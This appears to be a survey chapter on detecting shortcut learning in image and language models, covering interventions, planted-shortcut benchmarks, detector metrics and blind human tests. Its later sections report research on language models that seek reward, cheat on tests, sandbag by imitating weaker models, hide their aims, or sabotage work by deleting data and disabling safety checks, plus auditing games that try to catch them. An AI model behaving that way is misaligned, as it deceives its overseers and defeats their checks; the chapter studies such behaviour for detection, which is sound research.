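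| Dataset and network | Worst-group accuracy, original | After muting, 50 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.3% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% |

Average accuracy rose too, so the muted features had been lowering accuracy overall on these balanced test sets. When Le and colleagues disconnected whole neurons in a smaller network trained on skin images, it hardly helped. The networks are different, but the contrast suggests that a sparse autoencoder can separate much of what single neurons mix together. For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted the first few features, then stayed level until more than 70% were muted. Those first features were the ones most correlated with the background, so they held most of the removable shortcut.

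Even after the muting, AlexNet, an older network, did much worse on its worst group than ResNet50. The autoencoder may have failed to separate the shortcut from the rest, or the conflicting images may be hard for AlexNet in any case. Incomplete removal can also be hard to notice. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical image embeddings, cites work showing that directions associated with bias may persist after an attempt to project them out. An unchanged prediction after removal may therefore mean that the model ignored the feature or that some of the feature is still there.

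### Changing what the model has learned

Some interventions change the training and keep the test the same. A recent example from materials science uses X-ray diffraction. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing peaks called Bragg reflections that depend on its structure. A team at Case Western Reserve University led by Redad Mehdi trained two networks to estimate the amounts of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes the results, which the team published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026.

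Both networks trained first on ordinary photographs and last on just 250 measured diffraction patterns. One also trained on simulated patterns in between. The two were similarly accurate on conventional tests, but robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network without the simulation stage relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections.

The extra stage is the main reported difference between the networks, so it probably caused the change in what they used. A plausible explanation is that simulated patterns have the right peaks but lack the noise of a particular instrument, so a network can learn from them only by using the peaks. The networks scored alike, so the comparison cannot reveal a shortcut on its own, and Mehdi's team needed the robustness tests and maps to find out what each network was using.

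In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to a proxy that can't be removed by editing an image. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers want the model to learn the behaviour that the grader rewards, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that has learned the intended behaviour.

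To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite information. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The first copy should break the promise more often if the grader's preference has more influence on the model, and the second should do so more often if the leadership's does.

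Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a capable model may detect that such a statement is a test and give the answer it predicts the tester wants. It may also treat an odd claim in a prompt as false, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of loop.

They tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

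In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because all the documents discuss honesty. This side effect makes each copy's rate hard to interpret on its own, but it matters less for the difference between the two copies because both share it.

The later version might also have absorbed the documents better without becoming more inclined to follow graders. The researchers' coding experiments make this less likely. Across 14 evaluations, they used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and set either the grader against another party or two other parties against each other. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the results for pairs without a grader changed comparatively little. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat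 on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts can miss reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to bring out the behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted on its preferences in 39–42%. In at least some transcripts, then, the models acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning the grader in their reasoning.

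### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

Painting a marker out of an X-ray may leave an unnaturally smooth patch, and the network may react to that patch instead of to the missing marker. Ahsan and colleagues mention this risk as one reason to avoid editing medical images. An investigator can check for it by painting over an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. It also helps to add the marker to an image that lacks it. If removing the marker lowers the disease score and adding it raises the score, an editing trace is a less likely explanation, because both images were edited but their scores moved in opposite directions.

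Some features cannot be changed without changing others. To remove the cue "hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise", GPT-4o has to shorten one sentence or lengthen the other, and either edit affects the content. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. They also removed several cues together when they occurred in the same text, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what each cue contributes. In a stricter test on CivilComments, they removed one cue and kept the others. Removing interjections, which had seemed to shift BERT's predictions by 24 points, no longer had a significant effect.

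Removing one cue at a time can cause the opposite error if a model has a second shortcut to fall back on. Suppose a network computes a score of

$$s = 3 \times \text{marker} + 3 \times \text{border} - 2$$

and answers "diseased" whenever $s$ is above zero. With both cues present, the score is 4. Without the marker it is 1, and without the border it is also 1, so the answer stays "diseased" in both cases. An investigator who removed each cue separately and looked only at the answers would clear the model of using either, although it uses nothing else. Removing both brings the score to −2 and changes the answer. Recording the score as well as the answer would also have revealed the problem. Kuhn and colleagues met something like this with photographs of faces, where the model used another shortcut once they had removed the first.

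Effects can also vary between inputs, and an average hides this. A mean fall of 15 points could be a fall of 15 points on every text, or a fall of 100 points on 15% of them and no change on the rest. The second pattern would be far more serious for the people whose cases are in that 15%. In the o3 experiments, the trend towards the grader was stronger on some coding evaluations than on others. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because the same model may respond to a user's satisfaction in ordinary conversation and to its grader on tasks that resemble its training.

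## Benchmarks with planted shortcuts

Suppose a clustering program returns ten groups of X-rays, and interventions confirm that the model relies on a spurious feature in three of them. The program has found three shortcuts, but nobody knows how many, if any, it missed. A result of zero is even harder to interpret, because either a sound model or a poor detector could produce it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) scored how much ImageNet models rely on regions outside the object, but could not check those scores against ground truth because labels for real spurious correlations rarely exist at scale.

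Researchers test detectors on models trained on datasets in which they have planted shortcuts. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues list such datasets among the deliberately induced spurious correlations, alongside data attackers have poisoned and watermarks used to prove who owns a model.

### How to plant a shortcut

For example, Kuhn and colleagues planted a shortcut in knee X-rays for a model that separates healthy knees from moderately arthritic ones. They used the letter L or R that radiographers place beside a joint, which has no bearing on arthritis. They cut the letters out of a hand X-ray and pasted the correct one into a corner of the knee image, varying the corner and rotating the letter by up to five degrees. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier stamped "MGH" on knee X-rays for the same purpose.

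Benchmark designers then choose how closely the planted feature tracks the label. Kuhn and colleagues put the marker on 50% of the 1,000 healthy training images and 2.5% of the 1,000 arthritic ones, so 95% of marked images are healthy. But a model that used only the marker would classify just 74% of the training images correctly, because half the healthy knees have no marker. Learning what arthritis looks like would therefore still improve its training accuracy.

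The correlation alone does not determine whether a model will take the shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that it also matters how easily the model can learn the spurious feature and how hard the intended task is. A network that sees only shades of grey cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the label. They measure the combined effect by training the same network twice, once in the ordinary way ($M_{\text{ordinary}}$) and once with extra weight on small groups ($M_{\text{reweighted}}$), and comparing the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst group:

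$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ordinary}})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation makes the task much harder for an ordinary model. On Waterbirds, $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

After training, the experimenter has to confirm that the model learned the shortcut. Kuhn and colleagues tested 100 images from each of the four groups and found the low accuracy on marked arthritic knees described earlier. But a gap between groups is not quite proof. Bell and colleagues built a control set of animals and plants photographed in Asia and Europe, where a simple classifier could not identify the continent from the image better than chance. Accuracy still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5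 points, about half the 12.7 points for Waterbirds. Adding and removing the cue, as in the previous section, is a better check.

The detector must then work without information about the planted shortcut, but validation data can leak that information. In Waterbirds, the background correlates with the type of bird in the training images but not in the official validation set. Using that set to choose a detector's settings therefore provides information that an investigator with an ordinary dataset lacks, so Konforti and colleagues drew a new validation set from the training images.

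### Scoring a detector

Recall is the share of planted shortcuts that a detector finds. A detector that flags every model has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without a count of false alarms on clean models.

Suppose a hospital group runs 200 models, 10 of which have a shortcut, and a detector with 80% recall flags 8 of those 10. If it also flags 20% of the 190 clean models, it raises 46 alarms, and only 17% are correct. If it flags 2% of the clean models, it raises about 12 alarms, and two thirds are correct. Recall is the same in both cases, but at the 20% rate the staff would soon stop looking at the alarms.

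*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) measures both detections and false alarms by training on a clean version and a planted version of each dataset. The detector identified the shortcut class in 79% of the planted datasets and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. It was less accurate on the classes without a shortcut in the planted datasets, at 83%. The number of false alarms therefore depends on which clean cases the experimenter includes.

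Methods that return groups of images are harder to score, because a returned group may overlap only partly with the planted slice. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use two thresholds. A returned group $\hat S$ belongs to a planted slice $S$ if

$$\frac{|\hat S \cap S|}{|\hat S|} \geq 0.8,$$

and the detector has found the slice if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

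Suppose a planted slice has 100 images and a detector returns two separate groups of 50, with 45 and 40 images from the slice. Both groups belong to the slice and together cover 85% of it, so the detector has found it. If the second group had one fewer image from the slice, its precision would be 0.78 and it would no longer count as belonging to the slice. Coverage would drop to 45%, and the detector would have missed the slice.

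*GH-ESD* (2025) gives this sensitivity as the reason why most work on slice discovery reports precision@k instead, the share of a group's $k$ most typical members that belong to the planted slice. Konforti and colleagues match each of the $n$ planted slices $S_i$ to whichever returned group $\hat S_j$ fits it best, and average the results:

$$\text{precision@10} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j P_{10}(S_i, \hat S_j).$$

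Here $P_{10}$ is that share for the ten most typical members. Taking the maximum makes this score generous, since returning nineteen meaningless groups along with one good one doesn't lower it. The maximum also rewards luck. If a planted slice makes up 10% of the images and a detector returns 20 random groups, the average group will have a precision@10 of 0.1, but the best of the 20 will average about 0.3, so a score of 0.3 would be no evidence of skill.

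Other detectors rank images by how likely they are to contain the cue, and AUROC is the chance that an image with the cue ranks above one without it. As with the timestamps in the probing experiments, precision can be poor despite a high AUROC when the cue is rare. Suppose 10 images out of 10,010 contain the cue, and 100 clean images rank above all of them. The AUROC is 0.99, but a person who inspects the first 100 images will not find the cue. Average precision, which Pahde and colleagues report alongside AUROC, would be low here.

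Some researchers skip these scores and judge a detector by how much a model improves once they act on its output. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) is a good argument against this, because its improvement came from how it used the flagged examples rather than from better detection. Its method for spotting training examples that encourage shortcuts had an F1 score of 0.64, slightly worse than the 0.69 of a simpler filter. But models trained with the method were 17.8 points more accurate than those trained with the filter, because the method corrected the flagged examples' influence on training, while the filter discarded the examples.

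### From Waterbirds to newer image sets

For several years, researchers tested mainly on Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds, introduced in 2019 alongside group DRO, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land and water scenes. CelebA has 202,599 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Nobody planted its shortcuts, but the labels make some of them easy to measure. The usual task is to identify blond hair, and models do badly on blond men because few appear in the training data.

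Results on CelebA are not always comparable, because studies can choose different labels and slices. Konforti and colleagues, for example, used sex as the label and had two slices to find, one of blond men and one of women with heavy makeup.

How well a method ranks can also depend on the benchmark. Bell and colleagues compared published results for methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. ImageNetBG is meant to test reliance on backgrounds, but it had hardly any shortcut to find, since an ordinary model's accuracy varied between groups by a standard deviation of only 0.65 points.

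The newer datasets in the table differ in how much of the shortcut is artificial. The last column shows the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary model, which is a vision transformer for the first three datasets and a ResNet50 for UrbanCars.

| Set | Cue | Training images with the cue | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | Letter marker | 50% of healthy, 2.5% of arthritic | 37.3% |
| Skin lesions | Coloured bandage | 1,000 of 2,000 benign, 10 of 2,000 malignant | 51.7% |
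| ImageNet-W | Chinese watermark | Many cartons, no storage boxes | 69.0% |
| UrbanCars | Background and a nearby object | Each matches the label 95% of the time | 20.0% |

The knee shortcut is entirely artificial. In the skin set, the bandages on benign lesions are real, but those on malignant lesions are cutouts that Kuhn and colleagues added with an image editor. Every image in the conflicting group has therefore been edited, and the editing itself could cause some of the model's errors there. Pasting bandages onto benign lesions as well would help to separate the effect of the editing from the effect of the bandages.

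ImageNet-W uses a shortcut that already exists in ImageNet, where many carton images have watermarks. Kuhn and colleagues trained on 300 carton images and about as many storage box images, then tested on 100 unmarked images of each class and on the same images with a watermark added. The images in each pair differ only in the watermark, so the test set also serves as an intervention on the watermark.

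In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each image combines a car with two shortcuts, a background and another object. According to Wang and Lu, the background and object each match the car's label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of one another. Both match in about 90% of images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that an ordinary model trained on this data scored 98.5% on images like those in training. Its accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 10.1 points lower when only the object was, and 61.4 points lower when both were. An investigator who tested one cue at a time and added the two losses would expect a drop of about 18 points, and would badly underestimate how much the model depends on the two cues together. A detector that identified only the background would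 also leave most of the loss in accuracy unexplained.

### dcbench and SpotCheck

A single dataset contains only one or two shortcuts, so a detector can do well on it by luck. *Domino* introduced a much larger test, dcbench, which contains hundreds of trained models and lists the slices on which each is supposed to fail.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark's 886 public settings. Each has a trained ResNet18, a validation set on which the detector looks for slices, and a test set for scoring it. In 520 settings, the slice results from a correlation between two attributes of CelebA faces, which the experimenters created by selecting the training images. Another 118 settings contain an ImageNet subclass that is rare in training, and 248 contain a subclass with wrong labels. Only the 520 correlation settings test for shortcuts, so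 an average over all 886 would partly measure how well a detector finds mislabelled data.

Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, SpotCheck, uses drawings of simple shapes. The model has to say whether a drawing contains a square, and the drawings vary in properties such as the shapes' colour, size and texture. To create a slice, the experimenters pick a combination of properties, such as a square together with a circle, and mislabel every training image that has it. They know every property of every image, so they can check that the model fails only on the planted slices. Their 100 models were 99% accurate outside the slices and almost always wrong inside them. The experimenters can therefore calculate a false discovery rate, which they couldn't do if a model might have other, unlisted weaknesses.

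They then repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 because the task was harder. The table combines their discovery rates with the precision@10 scores that Yu and colleagues report for dcbench.

| Method | SpotCheck, discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | dcbench correlation | dcbench rare | dcbench wrong labels |
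|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | – | – | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | – | – | – |

MCSD, Yu and colleagues' own method, looks for high-error images that are one another's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It did best on all three kinds of slice. But on the correlation slices, fewer than half of its ten most typical images belonged to the planted slice, so a person viewing them might well miss the feature they were supposed to share.

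PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues developed, came first in both of their experiments and last on dcbench. CB-SLICE also came first in almost every comparison that its developers ran. In all three papers, the people who ran the test had developed the top-ranked method.

This need not mean that anyone cheated, because the choice of test can easily change which method performs best. PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional summary of the classifier's own activations, but Yu and colleagues seem to have given every method embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. They also scored only the worst slice in each setting, whereas PlaneSpot's advantage on COCO came partly from models with several slices. When a COCO model had one broadly defined slice, Domino did better than PlaneSpot.

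The newest comparison, by Konforti and colleagues in 2026, found similar results for ordinary networks, on which CB-SLICE cannot run. Domino had a precision@10 of 0.53 on Waterbirds, 0.61 on CelebA and 0.75 on MetaShift. Spotlight scored no higher than 0.25 on any dataset or type of model, although it found 79% of the slices in SpotCheck.

Konforti and colleagues planted two kinds of error in their set of digit sums. They created a shortcut by colouring red 90% of the images that show a pair of 1s, and they planted an error without a shortcut by making pairs of 2s rare. HiBug2, which checks the model's accuracy on combinations of named attributes, scored 0.55, the highest among methods that work on ordinary networks.

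### Text and language models

Planting a cue in text is easy. Singh, for example, put negative film reviews in capitals. Many studies of language instead test whether a detector can rediscover shortcuts that earlier researchers reported. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with word overlap and negation, and their program found both. However, a language model proposed the candidate cues, and its training data probably included papers on these two shortcuts. A newly planted cue would be a fairer test because it could not have been described in the model's training data.

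They also report that the program found no shortcuts on film reviews, and they present this as the correct answer. The result is useful as a check on false alarms, but nobody knows for certain that those classifiers had no shortcut.

*Bad Genius* (2026) introduces Syn-Ledger, a benchmark for systems that search through files to answer questions. It tests the harness, the software around a language model that selects which documents the model reads. A harness is supposed to find the relevant documents by their content, but in Syn-Ledger these documents also tend to have short, regular filenames, sit in shallow folders and come early in the search results. The other two cues are a record's position in a list and the file format. A harness could score well by opening files with short names near the top of the search results.

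The benchmark stores these cues separately from the documents' contents, so an experimenter can change the filenames while keeping the question, the answer and the records the same. This is rarely possible with photographs. The developers checked their construction with five changes that neutralise the cues and five placebo changes. The placebos are a useful control because a system that does worse after any change at all may be fragile rather than reliant on the cue.

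### What a planted test can establish

A model may not use the feature that experimenters planted. Kuhn and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their main tests because vision transformers are robust to its shortcut. They give a worst-group accuracy of over 90%, although the earlier study they cite measured 89.3%. Both figures are higher than the 87% that Bell and colleagues list for the best of 22 training methods applied to an older convolutional network on Waterbirds. A detector that finds no background shortcut in such a transformer may well be right, but a benchmark that assumes the model uses the planted feature would count this as a miss.

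Vision transformers can learn shortcuts, as the knee and skin results show. But a cue that one network relies on may not affect another, so experimenters have to check every new model. In Plumb and colleagues' COCO experiment, only 65 of 90 models learned all the slices planted in them. Yu and colleagues found that some of the dcbench models did better on a supposedly weak slice than on the data as a whole.

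Plumb and colleagues sensibly dropped the failed cases, but this made the test easier. When experimenters tried to plant several slices at once, models tended not to learn the narrowly defined ones, such as elephants with people, which are also the hardest for detectors to find.

Planted cues also tend to be conspicuous. Pahde and colleagues used medical data that contained both planted and real cues. When they clustered heatmaps of skin images, the images with a planted black circle formed a clear group, because the circle appears in roughly the same place in each image. The images with rulers, a real cue, were scattered across the map. Clustering attributions from an inner layer separated both cues. If they had tested only the circle, the two approaches would have looked equally good.

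Some planted cues were hard for some methods to detect. A change in brightness, which has no location, was hard to find by grouping the network's neurons but easy to find from heatmaps. In SpotCheck, every method was worse at finding slices that depended on the square's position.

Most tests plant a single shortcut, which probably makes detectors look better than they are. In SpotCheck, discovery rates fell for every method as the number of slices rose from one to three, often because a detector merged two slices. It is also unclear whether slices created with wrong labels, as in SpotCheck, behave like shortcuts that a model learns by itself, a question Plumb and colleagues leave open.

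The main reply to these objections is that only planted shortcuts provide a full list of right answers, which researchers need to count what a detector missed. Some earlier studies used a worse substitute, the error rate of the groups that a detector returned. A random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% even though the images have nothing in common. The measure can also exaggerate a model's failures on images that do share a feature. If a model is right about 90% of zebras pictured with people, and a detector returns only the other 10%, the model will seem to fail on all such pictures.

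Planting shortcuts also lets an experimenter change one factor at a time, and the effects of these changes seem to carry over to realistic data better than detectors' scores do. PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 88% on drawings to 48% on photographs, even with looser thresholds, and Spotlight dropped from second place to third. But on both kinds of image, detectors did worse when there were more slices and when the slices were narrower. A planted test is therefore more useful for learning what makes a detector fail than for predicting how often it will succeed. If a detector misses a large, simple cue that the model demonstrably uses, that is strong evidence against it, but finding such a cue is only weak evidence that it would find a faint one in a hospital's archive.

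On real data, researchers can at least check whether acting on a finding helps more than acting at random. When Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to chest X-rays, its slices pointed to frontal views of ill patients and side views of healthy ones, so they added more such images to the training set and retrained the model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% when they added the same number of random images. This suggests that the slices were informative, but it doesn't show how many others the method missed.

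## Blind tests with human investigators

Most detection tools rely on a person to look at heatmaps, groups of images or written descriptions and decide whether something is wrong. A tool can highlight a planted tag in every image and still fail if nobody thinks the tag matters. Testing for this failure requires investigators who don't know what the shortcut is.

### Explanations for known and unknown signals

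In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to resolve a conflict in earlier research. Some researchers had used explanations to expose shortcuts, such as a network's reliance on background snow to recognise wolves. But people in user studies struggled to diagnose models using similar explanations. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the successes mostly involved shortcuts that somebody already suspected.

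They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the signal $c$, they added it to images $x$ that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction switched to the class $j$ that the signal accompanied in training:

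$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

They then tested three families of explanation. The first was feature attribution, which produces heatmaps, and they compared four ways of computing them. For the second, concept activation, they used TCAV, the score described earlier for a model's sensitivity to a named concept. For bone age, the concepts were six regions of the hand that radiologists examine, plus the planted signals. The third was training-point ranking, which estimates how much each training image influenced the model's error on a test image and shows the investigator the most influential images.

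Three measures cover the situations an investigator might face:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's explanation of an image containing the signal with an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal.
- The unknown-signal measure compares spurious and normal models on images without the signal. If their explanations look alike, an investigator who sees only such images gets no warning.
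- The false-alarm measure compares the two kinds of model on images with the signal. A variant, used in the table below, compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one for the spurious model.

For heatmaps, the score is a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for bone age.

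| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to do so when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in normal models (0.76) than in spurious ones (0.71). A highlighted tag would therefore have given an investigator little reason to conclude that the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag, but its heatmaps were also the most similar across models. Earlier work had found that methods of this kind hardly respond to changes in a network's upper layers.

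The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps showed no sign of a problem, but on their own scale, three of the four methods produced heatmaps that were only weakly similar between spurious and normal models. However, two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and an investigator usually has only one model to examine.

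TCAV produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but scores for ordinary concepts alone, such as the wrist, did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. Training-point ranking also depended on knowing the signal. If the test image contained the signal, more of the influential training images did too. But in spurious models, a larger share of those images came from the same class as the test image, which investigators would normally take as a good sign.

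### Why blur was harder to find

Methods that could find the tag failed on the blurred background. Heatmaps barely matched it, and TCAV detected it poorly even with blur supplied as a concept. This is probably partly because a tag is a small object with sharp edges, so viewers can name it when it is highlighted. Blur has no outline and covers a large area, so viewers who see a highlighted background might suspect the grass, the furniture or the lighting.

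Adebayo and colleagues tested cutting images into segments and treating each segment as a possible concept. This isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The size of the blur effect is uncertain because the appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 under a different label for what appears to be the same comparison as the known-signal row. The TCAV result does not depend on those scores.

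### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

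| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to clearly reject it.

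However, all three types of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3 among participants who had not been warned, and the differences were statistically significant. With influential training images, the normal model also received a 3, so participants may have become more cautious in general. With heatmaps and TCAV, the normal model kept its 4, which suggests that participants noticed something about the spurious model. The ratings cannot show whether they noticed the planted signal, because someone can give a model a 3 for many reasons.

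The unknown-signal measure also represents a harder situation than many investigators face, because it uses only images without the signal. In a hospital archive where most collapsed lungs come with a drain, anyone who examines a few dozen cases will see drains. People can also find an unsuspected shortcut by reading individual heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they noticed the photographer's tag on horse pictures, but the user study is good evidence that people often miss such shortcuts.

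### Choosing the shortcut from a list

Kuhn and colleagues got a much better result by giving people words instead of heatmaps. Fifty participants read a description of each dataset and three responses in which language models had named a possible shortcut. Without seeing any images, they chose the response that seemed most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected from guessing, which is high because more than one response was often correct. Assuming participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise a correct response, they recognised one about 82% of the time.

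But before the study, Kuhn and colleagues checked that the correct attribute was always among the three responses, and they used only descriptions of the cluster that their program had already identified as the likely shortcut. Participants therefore didn't have to find the right cluster, and they knew there was a shortcut to choose.

They may not have needed any evidence about the model either. One response for the knee X-rays mentioned letters and numbers. Anyone who knows that arthritis is a joint disease could guess that this response was the odd one out, whether or not the network uses letters and numbers. The study could have tested this by asking another group to choose from plausible descriptions written without access to the model.

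The task as described also had no option for "no shortcut", so every participant shown a clean model would have had to name one, giving a false-alarm rate of 100%. Kuhn and colleagues call the participants' accuracy a lower bound because experts using the full system would also see the patches, which may be true for choosing from a prepared list. The study is good evidence that people can understand the descriptions, but it doesn't measure how often they would discover a shortcut themselves.

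### Auditing games

In blind tests called auditing games, one group of researchers trains a language model with a hidden problem, and a second group investigates the model without being told what to look for. The problem is often an aim or habit rather than a spurious feature, but investigators face a similar difficulty in both cases.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a blind game in which human teams investigated a model trained to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which extends the idea to 56 models and an AI investigator. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator playing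 the original game.

Two other games mixed problem models with clean ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used models that sandbag, meaning they perform worse on tests than they can. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used versions of Claude trained to sabotage work at Anthropic.

| Hidden problem | Investigator | Problems found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
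|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Reward hacking | AI, single runs | In 13% of runs | None included |
| Reward hacking | AI, many runs pooled | In 42% of attempts | None included |
| Sandbagging | One human team, no retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging | Same team, retraining allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sabotage | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
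| 14 different behaviours | AI, chat only | In 35.5% of runs | None included |
| 14 different behaviours | AI, chat and the best tool | In 58.0% of runs | None included |

All four teams in the original game investigated the same model, so their success is evidence about only one hidden objective. The game included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often the teams would have reported one that wasn't there.

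The sandbagging game suggests that false accusations can be common. The team had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would average two or three. They wrote that they were confident only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was a sandbagger. It imitated the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

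The clean models looked more suspicious than Cedar. The organisers had trained one to use too many double negatives and another to switch languages while reasoning. A third was an otherwise unmodified small model with inactive layers added to make it look much larger. The team was over 90% confident that each of these was sandbagging. In a second phase, the team could retrain the models. Training on one correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed Cedar. But training sometimes improved clean models too, and the team ran out of time to test every model on every task.

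The sabotage game went much better partly because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior. They sometimes deleted data or disabled safety checks openly. The AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the human auditor identified all five models within two hours.

Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged incriminating behaviour in individual conversations almost every time, but its final report and average scores did not reflect this because the clean models also behaved erratically, which raised the background level. The human succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

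### Why a useful tool may not help the investigator

AI investigators can repeat a game from the same starting point hundreds of times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. Researchers can therefore measure how much a tool helps. In Anthropic's replay of the reward-hacking game, interpretability tools and a program for searching the training data were key to the agent's success. The agent's main weakness was sticking to its first idea, so pooling many runs helped. Its developers had also used this game to improve it, so its success rates may be lower on other problems.

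Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent ten guesses per investigation and tested one additional tool at a time. In the best tool, a second language model wrote varied openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the technique gave it no advantage over ordinary chat, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never tried it.

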